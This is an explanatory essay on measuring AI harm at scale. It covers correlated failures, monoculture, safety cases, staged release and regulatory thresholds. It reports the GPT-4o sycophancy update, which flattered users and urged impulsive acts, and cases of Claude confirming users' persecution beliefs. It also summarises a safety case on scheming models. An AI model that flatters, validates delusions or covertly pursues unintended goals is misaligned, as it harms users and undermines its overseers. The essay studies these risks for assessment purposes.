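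An analyst can solve the problem with independent knowledge of how the instrument distorts the scores, which Qi calls an anchor. Qi's result is about traffic and doesn't show that every noisy score has this flaw. Still, an AI evaluator who uses a judge's risk scores to forecast catastrophes should check the judge against cases whose true danger is known. If none of those cases are near the catastrophic end of the scale, the evaluator may have no anchor where it is most needed.

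A near miss may also indicate how likely a failure was without indicating how bad it would have been. The elicitation probabilities that Jones and colleagues extrapolate indicate likelihood but not severity. Fitting their straight line to severities instead would not work if the severities were heavy-tailed. For Pareto losses with a mean of 1 and an index of 1.2, a line through the 1-in-100 and 1-in-1,000 losses would put the one-in-a-million loss at about 190, when it is about 17,000.

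Schwarzer and Niekum also tested their training method, which is meant to make forecasts easier, on a measure closer to severity. They trained an agent to cross a grid to a goal while avoiding traps. They scored it on each layout by its regret, which is how far its expected result fell short of the best possible one. About 0.15 percent of layouts contained many traps, so a test of 96 layouts usually included none of these, while a deployment of 1,920 included about three.

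The special training reduced the squared error in forecasts of the worst regret 14-fold, about the same as the 15-fold reduction from ordinary training for better results. It did better than ordinary training only when the researchers also corrected the forecasts using past errors, with a 52-fold reduction compared with 26-fold. The special training also cut the worst regret itself to less than a third of its original value, so the forecasts improved without a loss of safety.

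The grid is small enough that the researchers could calculate the exact regret for every layout, and no layout could produce an unlimited loss. They also improved the forecasts when they estimated the scores from one to 16 attempts per layout, which is closer to how developers would have to test a real agent. A developer who wanted to do the same for severity would first need a score that rises with the harm done and has no upper limit.

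## Failures shared by many users and small effects that accumulate

Even moderately severe failures can do great harm if they reach every user at once. Suppose an assistant has N = 100 million users, and each has a p = 1 in 10,000 chance of receiving a dangerous reply each day. If the failures are independent, about 10,000 users a day receive one. The standard deviation is √[Np(1 − p)], or about 100, so the daily count is nearly always between 9,700 and 10,300.

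Now suppose all these failures are a single shared failure, meaning that one cause, such as a faulty instruction sent to every copy of the model, affects many users together. On 9,999 days out of 10,000 nothing happens, and on the other day all 100 million users receive a dangerous reply. The average is still 10,000 dangerous replies a day, but the standard deviation is about a million. The system would have a 69 percent chance of going ten years without a shared failure.

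Most real systems probably lie between these extremes. If the failures of any two users have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the total is

Np(1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1)ρ].

The term in square brackets is the design effect that statisticians use for groups of similar prompts. With 100 million users, a correlation of 0.0001 raises the standard deviation from 100 to 10,000, which is as large as the mean. A correlation that small would be very hard to detect in a test.

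Dependence between failures doesn't change the expected total harm if each failure does the same harm however many others occur, but it does if people can cope with a few failures and not with many. Suppose doctors can treat a million people a day, and an untreated person suffers 10 units of harm instead of 1. On average, the independent failures then cause 10,000 units a day and the shared failure causes 99,100, because 99 million people go untreated on the day it happens.

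### More prompts do not mean more chances to see a shared cause

However many prompts it uses, a test can find a shared cause of failures only if the cause is present during the test, at least one prompt triggers it, and the scoring rule counts the result as a failure. When all three conditions hold, a few prompts may be enough, since the fault affects everyone.

Sending 10,000 prompts to one model version gives a developer 10,000 observations of its replies, but only one observation of whether a new version introduces a fault. To estimate how often updates introduce faults, the developer has to count updates. If 20 updates introduced none, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the chance that an update introduces a fault is 14 percent, however many prompts the developer ran on each.

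### How harm grows with reach

When one model serves everyone, the expected number of people affected grows in proportion to the number of users, as it does for independent failures, but the variation around that number grows faster. With ten times as many users, the standard deviation for independent failures grows only about threefold, so the total becomes more predictable relative to its size. For a shared failure, the standard deviation grows tenfold, so the total is no more predictable relative to its size than before.

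Harm from a bad update can grow more slowly than the number of users, because a larger user base reports the problem sooner. Suppose the developer notices after 1,000 complaints, and one failure in 100 leads to a complaint. About 100,000 failures then occur before the developer notices, whether the product has a million users or a billion. Further harm is proportional to the number of users and the time the repair takes. This reasoning fails if users like the fault or can't see it.

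When someone discovers a weakness and passes it on, the harm can grow faster than the number of users. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, mention that computer security researchers often draw a comparison with farming, where a single pathogen can attack a whole field of identical crops. In a simple model, while discovery is unlikely, ten times as many users means ten times the chance that someone finds a working jailbreak and ten times as many people who could copy it, so the expected harm grows a hundredfold. Once discovery is practically certain, only the number of people who could copy the jailbreak matters, and harm grows in proportion to the number of users. The developer may be able to fix the weakness for everyone with one patch.

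Instances acting together may do no harm until their number passes some threshold. One trading agent that sells shares after misreading a news report hardly affects the price, but a million agents that make the same mistake in the same minute could cause a crash. Instances can also influence one another, and ten times as many instances have about 100 times as many possible pairs. Having more pairs doesn't necessarily mean more harm, because instances can correct one another's mistakes. A test that runs one instance at a time measures neither the threshold nor the influence instances have on one another.

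Some effects spread from person to person. If each person who believes a false rumour convinces r others on average, and r is below 1, one initial believer leads to 1/(1 − r) believers in total. That is 2 when r is 0.5 and 10 when r is 0.9. When r is above 1, the rumour can keep spreading until there are no new people to convince. As long as r stays fixed and below 1, harm grows in proportion to reach. But a widely used assistant could raise r, because people who hear the rumour may ask the same assistant about it and get the same wrong answer. At very high reach, growth slows because most people have already heard the rumour.

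### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

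The update combined several changes involving user feedback, the model's memory of earlier chats and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. One rewarded the model in training based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the release, the new version generally did well in offline tests, which use prepared sets of prompts, and the small number of users OpenAI gave it to seemed to like it. But none of the tests in the release process measured sycophancy, and the safety tests that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the favourable user trial, a decision it later called wrong. The software developer Willison (2025) thinks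 the biggest mistake of the episode was letting automated tests and user trials overrule the company's experts.

The user trial had the same weakness as the training because both relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A larger trial would have measured approval more precisely without showing that the model was getting approval in the wrong way.

OpenAI found the problem by monitoring early use and user feedback over the two days after the release. By Sunday, 27 April, the company could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the effect. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Neither account includes an estimate of how many people the update harmed.

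By then OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. If this update was one of the five and the only bad one, the 95 percent confidence interval for the chance that such an update goes wrong is 0.5 to 72 percent.

### Effects too small to count as failures

A judge could flag a sycophantic reply, but other effects may be too slight to notice in any one conversation. Suppose that talking to an assistant raises the share of users who favour one side in a referendum by 0.1 percentage points. Among 100 million users, that is 100,000 people. Every reply might pass every safety test, and the formula for total harm would give zero. Researchers would need about 3.9 million people who used the assistant and as many who didn't to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the shift in an experiment.

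The direction of the effect matters as much as its size. If the assistant nudged each user by the same amount but in a random direction, the nudges would almost cancel out, and the typical net effect would be about 10 people instead of 100,000.

A pass rate also can't reveal uniformity of opinion, because evaluators score replies one at a time and uniformity shows only when many replies are compared. If a million students asked for an essay topic and all got the same sensible suggestion, an evaluator would still find each reply acceptable.

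Epidemiologists have long dealt with harms of this kind. *Sick individuals and sick populations* (Rose, 1985) distinguished the causes of individual cases from the causes of a population's rate of disease. Rose's best-known point is that many people at small risk can produce more cases than a few people at high risk. *Distribution of Major Health Risks* calls this one of the most fundamental axioms of prevention. If 1 million vulnerable users each have a 1 percent chance of harm and 99 million others each have a 0.1 percent chance, the vulnerable group has 10,000 cases and the others have 99,000. A developer that protected only the vulnerable group would fail to prevent about nine-tenths of the cases.

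Walsh, Wallace and colleagues tested Rose's point in *How many future dementia cases would be missed*, which followed people for 29 years. Most cases of dementia occurred in people whose risk had looked normal, and most of the high-risk people never developed it. But not every disease follows this pattern, and *Gains in life expectancy in the Australian population* points out that targeting the high-risk group can be more efficient when many cases are concentrated there. Finding out whether AI harms follow Rose's pattern therefore requires measuring them in both high-risk and normal-risk users.

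A measure that greatly benefits a population may offer little to each person in it. Rose called this the prevention paradox, and *Prevention, precision prevention and precision medicine* restates it. Users would not thank a developer for removing the 0.1-point nudge, because they had never noticed it.

### When many people rely on the same algorithm

Switching between assistants would offer some protection if their errors differed. Researchers study the effects of shared errors in algorithmic monoculture, where many decision-makers rely on one algorithm. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that monoculture can make decisions worse overall, even if the algorithm never breaks down and is more accurate than the people it replaces.

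In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, two firms hire one candidate each, in random order. Each firm picks the best remaining candidate according to either its own evaluator or a shared algorithm. They proved that, under two fairly natural conditions on the rankings, there is always some algorithm that is more accurate than the evaluators but leaves the firms with worse hires in total than if both had used their own evaluators. Each firm would still choose this algorithm, regardless of what the other did.

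For example, suppose only one of three candidates is good. Each firm's own evaluator ranks that candidate first 60 percent of the time, and the shared algorithm does so 70 percent of the time. When either ranks someone else first, the good candidate is equally likely to be second or third.

- If both firms use the algorithm, they hire its first two choices, and the good candidate is among them 85 percent of the time.
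- If both use their own evaluators, the first firm hires the good candidate 60 percent of the time. When it doesn't, the second firm's independent ranking still finds that candidate 70 percent of the time. The total is 60 + 40 × 0.7, or 88 percent.

Two firms that share a hiring algorithm lose the benefit of a second opinion on candidates. But a firm that drops the algorithm while its rival keeps it reduces its own chance of hiring the good candidate from 42.5 to 40.5 percent, so neither has a reason to switch alone.

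Later work suggests that the loss in hiring is often modest. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) finds that results can improve drastically when firms account for their rivals instead of just following the algorithm's ranking. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts an upper limit on the total loss in a similar market and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to pose a grave risk.

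Raghavan has since defended monoculture against some of its critics. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) reject the common objection that a shared algorithm shuts more people out of work. If the numbers of jobs and applicants are fixed, the same number of people end up without a job whether or not firms share an algorithm. They accept that the loss of independent information is a real drawback. Combining many different algorithms into one could recover that information, but they are unsure whether this is practical.

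Their reply about jobs doesn't carry over to most safety failures, because the number of people who can get dangerous medical advice isn't fixed. A patient who gets a wrong answer from one assistant may get the right one from another, unless all the assistants make the same mistake, in which case asking again gives false reassurance.

Evidence suggests that different language models make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent for random guessing. In a set of 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

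Some of this agreement may not come from shared defects. People as well as models pick tempting wrong answers, and if the answer key is wrong, two accurate models will agree on the right answer and both be marked wrong. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) shows that the amount of monoculture a researcher measures depends on which models and questions are included and on how much agreement is expected from independent models.

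Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring with real résumés. Each firm used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants for the same job description, then interviewed the top quarter. Even with 20 firms, about 20 percent of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had ranked people at random, the figure would have been 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3 percent. Some of that gap is to be expected, though, because competent firms would often agree about who is unqualified.

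Similar errors can also affect safety tests. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, the grader overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked their wrong answers correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. A safety judge that misses the same dangers as the tested model could pass the same dangerous replies every time.

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) looked for forecasting errors that models share, and then for the influence of those errors on people. GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini each estimated the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. That figure overstates how much the models have in common, because their errors on each event all include the same outcome. Two forecasters who answered "50 percent" to everything would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing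 any false belief.

Spiro found no clear sign that these errors had spread to people. On 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch, forecasts on the website Metaculus moved towards the models' answers, but movement towards the truth accounted for the shift. The study had only a 23 percent chance of detecting an influence of the size it estimated. Spiro also notes that Metaculus forecasters are unusually skilled and so less likely than most people to copy a chatbot.

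### Low rates in real conversations

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published rates for rare but worrying patterns in how people use their assistants. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The Australian Psychological Society converted this to 560,000 people, based on 800 million weekly users. OpenAI also estimated that 0.15 percent, or 1.2 million people, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and that about as many had conversations indicating possible suicidal planning. If the rates stayed the same, today's 1.2 billion weekly users would include 840,000 people in the first group and about 1.8 million in each of the other two. The groups overlap, and many people probably appear in more than one week, so adding the figures across groups or weeks would count some people more than once.

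Rates this low are sensitive to false alarms, as OpenAI acknowledges. If its method wrongly flagged one user in 2,000 for psychosis or mania, 400,000 of the 560,000 would be mistakes.

Many of these people would have had the same symptoms without ChatGPT. Suppose the assistant made matters worse for 1 percent of the 1.2 million people who showed signs of suicidal planning and better for 2 percent. Then 12,000 people a week would be worse off and 24,000 better off, but the published rate would not change.

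OpenAI's post also gives too little information to calculate the number of poor replies. It reports that such replies became 65 to 80 percent less common in real use, but not how common they were before. The test scores can't be used to estimate that, because OpenAI chose test conversations that its models had handled badly.

Anthropic's study *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring effects on users. The researchers used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment", in which a conversation leads someone to hold false beliefs, or to make judgements or take actions that don't reflect their own values. They distinguished conversations that could have this effect from those with signs that it had happened.

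| Finding | Share of conversations | Per 100 million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| User severely vulnerable, for example in a crisis | about 0.3% | about 300,000 |
| Severe potential to distort the user's view of reality | 0.076% | 76,000 |
| Signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% | 48,000 |
| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | 0.018% | 18,000 |

Sharma and colleagues suggest 100 million conversations a day as a conservative figure for a large chatbot. In some of the worst cases, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that spies or relatives were persecuting them, often over 30 to 50 or more exchanges as the story grew. A judge that read one reply at a time might have rated most replies as merely agreeable. Other users sent partners or family messages that Claude had drafted, and immediately regretted it.

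The researchers consider the last two rates in the table likely underestimates, because people often don't notice a distorted belief or don't return to report a regret. But classifier errors could also make the rates too high. The classifier's ratings were within one level of human raters' more than 95 percent of the time, a loose standard on a four-level scale. If it wrongly rated one conversation in 2,000 as having severe potential for distortion, those mistakes would account for about two-thirds of the 0.076 percent.

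The rates also depend on what people use Claude for. About 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, compared with less than 1 percent of those on software development. But software development made up about 40 percent of all conversations, so software conversations with that potential could account for up to 0.4 percent of all conversations. Relationship and lifestyle conversations would add about the same amount if they made up 5 percent of use. A chatbot with fewer programmers among its users would have a different overall rate.

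Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe potential more often than to the average conversation. Feedback of this kind helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. Such potential became more common in rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, though the researchers can't tell whether the model changed, the users changed, or users chose different conversations to rate.

To learn how much harm an assistant causes, researchers would have to compare its users with similar people who don't use it. Rose pointed out that when everyone in a population has the same exposure, comparing the sick with the healthy reveals only who is most susceptible. Sharma and colleagues found that signs of disempowerment were more common among vulnerable users, which may show who is susceptible without showing how much the assistant contributed. A developer could create a comparison group by choosing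 at random who gets an update first. But if the effects spread from person to person, some effects will reach the comparison group, and the difference between the groups will understate the harm.

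## What evidence can support a claim about harm at full reach

A company has to decide whether to release a model before anyone can compare its users with non-users. It can still write out its argument for release and let others look for weaknesses. Such an argument is called a safety case. It is a structured set of claims, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Assurance is the justified confidence that the argument provides.

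The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) describes what this argument needs for software. Developers should state which properties they claim, how dependable each one is, and what they assume about the system's surroundings. Testing alone is rarely enough evidence, so they usually need analysis as well. The surroundings matter because software can be dependable in one system and not in another. For example, guidance software that worked well in the Ariane 4 rocket failed catastrophically in Ariane 5.

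A test score is one premise in a safety case. Take the refund agent that can pay out at most $500 and had no failures on 520 test requests. Suppose the company claims that its expected wrongful payouts will stay below $300,000 a day. That conclusion needs five premises:

1. The failure rate on the test's inputs is below 0.57 percent, with 95 percent confidence.
2. Customers' requests resemble the test requests.
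3. The payment server rejects any refund above $500, whatever the model writes.
4. The agent handles at most 100,000 requests a day.
5. The model, its instructions and its tools stay as they were during the test.

Multiplying 0.57 percent by $500 and 100,000 requests gives $285,000. The test supports only the first premise. Without the fourth premise, the company could state a bound per request but not a daily total.

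### What reviewers found in DeepMind's safety case

In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its language model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. DeepMind argued that to cause such harm, a scheming model would need to understand its own situation and be as good at acting undetected as the most skilled humans. It used tests to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have both abilities.

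*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) checked this argument against the standards of safety-critical engineering. The review took six people about four person-months in total. The reviewers considered the results moderate evidence that the model did poorly on the abilities the tests measured, but only weak evidence that it lacked the abilities it would need to scheme in deployment.

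DeepMind also did not define severe harm in the safety case, so readers cannot tell which harms the case rules out or add up the ones it doesn't. The reviewers had to define it themselves as more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident. Even with this definition, a sound case would allow any number of incidents costing $900 million each.

The case also omitted the number of deployed copies. It covered "internal deployment", which could mean DeepMind's own staff or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. If each copy independently had a one-in-a-million chance of causing severe harm in a year, the chance of at least one incident would be 1 in 10,000 with 100 copies and 63 percent with a million. The number of copies makes no difference if the model lacks the abilities needed to cause severe harm. But if DeepMind is wrong about that,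 every copy has them, and the number of copies affects how much harm can follow.

The reviewers also doubted that severe harm requires stealth. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, causing an estimated $2 billion or more in losses in the United Kingdom alone. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after installing faulty code. These cases show that one change made through ordinary channels can do great damage, although Knight Capital's loss is below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold.

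The reviewers held the case to the standard for a release decision, but they couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used it to make one or meant it as research. They had limited contact with the company, so DeepMind might have been able to fill some of the gaps. They praised DeepMind for publishing an argument that outsiders could examine.

### The chance that the safety case is wrong

The chance that a safety case contains an unnoticed mistake may matter more than the failure rate the case claims. Strigini (2025) gives the example of new airliner models that have passed certification. If 90 percent of them have at most a 1-in-10-million chance of an accident per flight, but the other 10 percent have a 1-in-100 chance, a passenger on a new model faces a risk of about 1 in 1,000 per flight. Almost all of that risk comes from the models that were wrongly certified. In *How to reason about Risk,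 given Inevitable Doubt*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024) cite the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as evidence that such mistakes happen, and argue that risk assessments should include them explicitly.

Experience can remove this kind of doubt quickly when the bad systems fail often. After 1,000 flights without an accident, the risk in Strigini's example falls to about 1.5 in 10 million, because a model with a 1-in-100 accident rate would almost certainly have had one by then. If the bad models had an accident rate of 1 in 100,000, those 1,000 flights would hardly change the estimated risk.

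*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) raises a broader doubt about using safety cases for AI. Engineers developed safety cases for mature technologies whose hazards they understood. An argument about known hazards can't rule out unknown ones, and a polished safety case may make people feel safer than they should.

### Calculating harm for each kind of release

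Some researchers want developers to include exposure in the calculation from the start. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, propose doing so for cyberattacks and biological weapons. Their method has these steps:

1. Divide the danger into typical kinds of attack.
2. For each kind, estimate the yearly harm without AI as the number of attempts times the chance of success times the damage per success.
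3. Use test results and other evidence to estimate how the model changes those three numbers.
4. Recalculate the harm, subtract the harm without AI, and add up the differences.
5. Multiply the total by an exposure factor, which is 1 for public access through an API (a connection that lets other software use the model), lower for restricted access, and possibly higher if anyone can download the model.

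Small changes in several factors can multiply into a large change in total harm. Suppose criminals attempt some fraud a million times a year, succeed 1 percent of the time and take $10,000 per success, for a total of $100 million. If a model raises the number of attempts by a fifth and the success rate to 1.5 percent, the total becomes $180 million.

For the cyber example, Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs about $500 billion a year. They measure a model's ability mainly with a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in 2 of 10. They calculate that public API access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion a year in expected harm. To bring this down to $1 billion, a developer would have to reduce exposure to about 1.5 percent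 of the level under public access.

Anterola and colleagues describe these figures as illustrative. The $500 billion starting point has a 90 percent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and they chose the harm for each kind of attack so that the sum matched $500 billion. They also left out AI's help to defenders. About $50 billion of the total comes from phishing and other common attacks, which they believe defensive AI already handles well. If defensive AI prevented three-quarters of that harm, the total would fall to about $31 billion. They therefore make a strong claim only about public access, where the total stays above $1 billion even with the lowest starting point in the interval.

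The exposure factor is the hardest input to estimate, and Anterola and colleagues have no measurements for it. It depends on how often dangerous users pass identity checks, get around safeguards, steal accounts or obtain the model itself. The share of all users who keep access is a poor substitute. If a restricted release admits 1 percent of ordinary users but 10 percent of the criminals, the added harm may fall only to about $6.8 billion.

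They also propose a minimum trigger for stronger safeguards that does not depend on the dollar estimates. A model would reach it when the lower confidence bound on its success rate in the simulated attack exceeds zero. They intended this to prevent a single lucky run from deciding the outcome, but it does not, because the Clopper-Pearson bound they use is above zero after one success. For one success in ten attempts, the bound is 0.25 percent.

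### Separating failure, harm and severity

Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, calculates loss for a whole system, including its tools, permissions and safeguards. The central formula is

expected loss per use = P(failure) × P(harm, given a failure) × average severity of the harm.

Including the middle term lets developers test safeguards separately. Suppose a system has no failures in 520 representative trials, and its safeguards then stop all 60 failures that testers force. The 95 percent upper bounds are 0.57 percent for the failure rate and 4.9 percent for the chance that a failure gets past the safeguards. Multiplying them gives an upper bound of about 0.028 percent on the rate of harmful failures, with at least 90 percent confidence. Testing the whole system at once would take about 8,200 trials with no harmful failures to reach the same bound.

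This saving depends on whether the 60 forced failures resemble real ones. The bound is still high for a popular product, since it allows 280,000 harmful failures in a billion daily uses. The formula covers only harm that follows a failure, so Srivastava treats misuse and harm from intended behaviour separately.

R-BED also distinguishes three kinds of loss:

- Expected loss is the average. If one use in 10,000 fails, 1 percent of failures cause harm and each harm costs $200, a billion uses a day produce an expected loss of $200,000.
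- Stressed loss is the loss in a severe but plausible scenario. If a faulty update raises the failure rate to 10 percent for six hours, the same system loses $50 million. The developer doesn't have to estimate how likely this is.
- Tail loss describes the worst outcomes, for example the average loss on the worst 1 percent of days. Srivastava would calculate it only if the developer has a defensible loss distribution, which nobody has yet for AI.

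Developers can estimate a stressed loss without knowing the tail index, but the estimate depends on how bad a scenario they imagine. They could also ignore the estimate by calling every bad scenario implausible. Srivastava's rules require at least one stress scenario for each serious consequence and for any system with authority to act at scale. No one has tested whether the method improves decisions, and the refund agent used as an example is hypothetical.

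### Releasing a model in stages

Real use provides far more trials than any test, and a staged release limits how much can go wrong while a developer collects them. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) propose keeping the risk acceptable during a rollout and using safe operation at each scale to justify moving to the next. Salako and Muhammad explain that the method sets a conservative lower bound on the chance of no failures over a limited future period, then ties the size of the release to that bound.

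Suppose a model passes 10,000 test trials without a failure, and the developer then releases it in stages, each ten times as large as the last. The developer checks for failures at the end of each stage and stops the release if there were any. The third column uses the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate, calculated from all earlier trials and stages, assuming they had no failures. The last two columns assume that the true failure rate is one in a million.

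| Stage | Uses | Expected failures at the upper bound | Actual expected failures | Chance of reaching this stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 30 | 0.1 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 million | 27 | 1 | 90% |
| 3 | 10 million | 27 | 10 | 33% |
| 4 | 100 million | 27 | 100 | under 0.01% |
| 5 | 1 billion | 27 | 1,000 | under 0.01% |

The third column hardly changes because the evidence grows as fast as the release. A developer who could tolerate about 30 failures can therefore keep expanding the release tenfold as long as no failures appear at any stage. In this example, the staged release causes about 4 failures on average before it stops, whereas going straight to a billion uses would cause about 1,000.

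The developer has to notice the failures, though. If it notices only one in 100, the staged release causes about 430 failures on average. If it notices none, the release continues through every stage and causes about 1,100.

Staged release therefore works best for harms that are frequent, visible and reversible, such as wrong refunds that customers report and the company can repay. It works badly for rare catastrophes. With a failure rate of one in a billion, the model would have about a 90 percent chance of completing the first four stages without a failure, and then a 63 percent chance of at least one failure in the fifth. If that failure can kill thousands of people, stopping the release afterwards would be too late to prevent those deaths.

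Small release stages can also miss harms that require many users, such as a market crash caused by a million trading agents. An attacker who finds a weakness early may wait for the full release before using it. A stage that lasts a week also can't reveal an effect that takes six months to appear. A developer can lengthen the stages, but then faces more pressure to release updates before the last stage has finished.

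In *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, Koopman and Wagner (2020) accept that proving a driverless car safe enough before its first release may be impractical. They propose deploying cars whose expected safety is acceptable, even if there is a real chance that the risk is higher than desired, and then using feedback to reduce the uncertainty. This may be reasonable if each crash harms a few people and the company can quickly take the cars off the road, but it is much harder to justify when a single failure could harm millions.

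### Limiting who can use a model and what it can do

A developer can also limit reach permanently. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises proposals for "structured access", in which people use a model only through an interface that lets the developer enforce rules, monitor use and withdraw access. A developer who releases the model for download gives up most of this control, because they can't recall copies people have saved.

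Restricting a release to 5 percent of users cuts the expected number of failures by a factor of 20 if those users are typical. If losses follow a Pareto distribution with an index of 1.2, it would also reduce the typical largest loss by a factor of about 12. But it doesn't limit the severity of any one failure, which could still be enormous. Under Srivastava's rules, a percentage limit on exposure is therefore not enough when a serious consequence remains possible. The developer also needs a tested safeguard outside the model that blocks the route to that harm.

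Limits on permissions can cap severity directly, as the $500 limit on each refund does. A daily limit on all refunds would also cap the total loss from a shared failure, which the $500 limit cannot do. No comparable limit exists for information. Once a model has revealed how to make a weapon, the developer can't take the information back, even by cutting off the user.

### How the law treats reach and size

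The European Union's AI Act includes reach in its definition of systemic risk. Such a risk is specific to the most capable general-purpose models, can spread at scale, and significantly affects the European market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, rights or society. The Act presumes that a model is among the most capable if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. It lists other criteria for regulators to consider, and presumes that a model has wide reach if at least 10,000 registered businesses in the EU can use it.

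These figures determine which developers have extra duties, but not how much harm is acceptable. A model can exceed the training threshold before anyone uses it. Under the accompanying code of practice, developers should estimate risk and compare it with acceptance criteria. Ziosi and colleagues say the estimate may be a range of probabilities paired with a range of damage in euros, or just a label such as "moderate". They also find that developers often omit the safety margin the code requires to allow for weak tests, later improvements in the model and safeguards that stop working.

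According to Anterola and colleagues, New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53 require developers to address catastrophic risks, defined as risks of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. These thresholds apply to a single incident. An assistant that contributed to 1,000 deaths in a year, each in a different conversation, might never meet this definition, while one accident that seriously injured 51 people would. It may also be unclear whether a faulty update that harms users in thousands of conversations counts as one incident.

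Developers' thresholds can be hard to compare with these laws. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a framework whose thresholds mark the abilities at which a model without safeguards "may pose heightened risk of severe harm". That phrase gives no number of deaths or dollars, so on its own it doesn't show whether the developer means more or less harm than New York does by "catastrophic risk".

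### Tolerable risk in other industries

Regulators in older industries have put numbers on the risk they will accept, though the numbers measure different things.

| Regulator and activity | Approximate limit or goal | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| US Federal Aviation Administration, airliners | 1 in a billion per flight hour for each catastrophic failure condition | Failures per hour of use |
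| US Federal Aviation Administration, rocket launches | 0.0001 expected casualties per launch, and a one-in-a-million chance for any one person | Risk to the public as a whole, and to each person |
| US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, reactor accidents | 0.1 percent of a nearby resident's risk of death from other accidents | Risk to each person |
| UK Health and Safety Executive, general guide | 1 in a million deaths per person per year is "broadly acceptable" | Risk to each person |
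| US Bureau of Reclamation, dams | 0.001 expected deaths per year for each dam | Risk to the public as a whole |

When a product has 1.2 billion users, a small individual risk can be a large collective risk. If each user had a one-in-a-million chance per year of dying because of the product, about 1,200 people a year would die. That is 1.2 million times the 0.001 expected deaths a year allowed under the guideline for one dam.

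The choice between the individual limit and the dam guideline also determines whether testing can support the claim. Suppose one failure in 1,000 causes a death, and people send 4.4 billion messages a day. To show with 95 percent confidence that the product meets the individual limit, an evaluator would need about 4 million representative trials without a failure. A large developer could run that many. Showing that the product meets the dam guideline would take about 5 trillion.

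Neither limit transfers directly to a chatbot. A dam endangers people who may not have chosen the risk, while most chatbot users choose to use one. A chatbot's failures can also harm people who never use it. A chatbot may also save lives by giving good medical advice, and regulators would have to decide whether those lives offset the deaths it causes. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that people may accept different levels of risk depending on whether regulators count lives lost or changes in quality of life.

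Ziosi and colleagues point out that in aviation the regulator sets the acceptable rate of catastrophic accidents, while AI companies largely set their own thresholds. The companies also tend to judge each danger separately. If a model posed ten independent dangers, each with a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in a year, the chance of at least one catastrophe that year would be nearly 10 percent.

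### Whether to put numbers on the risk

In *Trustworthy quantitative arguments for the safety of AVs*, Strigini (2021) thinks numerical estimates are worth making even when the data are this thin. Many engineers distrust such estimates, and Strigini describes their advice as "don't make up numbers" and invest in good design and checking instead. But someone who approves a system has accepted some level of risk whether or not anyone has written it down, and a written estimate lets others challenge it. Without numbers, two experts can agree that an accident is "unlikely" when one means 1 percent and the other means 20 percent.

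Ziosi and colleagues warn that scores can hide uncertainty and give a false sense of precision, especially when people use them to compare very different dangers. Discrimination and damage to public trust are hard to express as numbers, so a total in dollars or deaths may leave them out. A developer under commercial pressure could also adjust uncertain inputs until the result fell below the limit.

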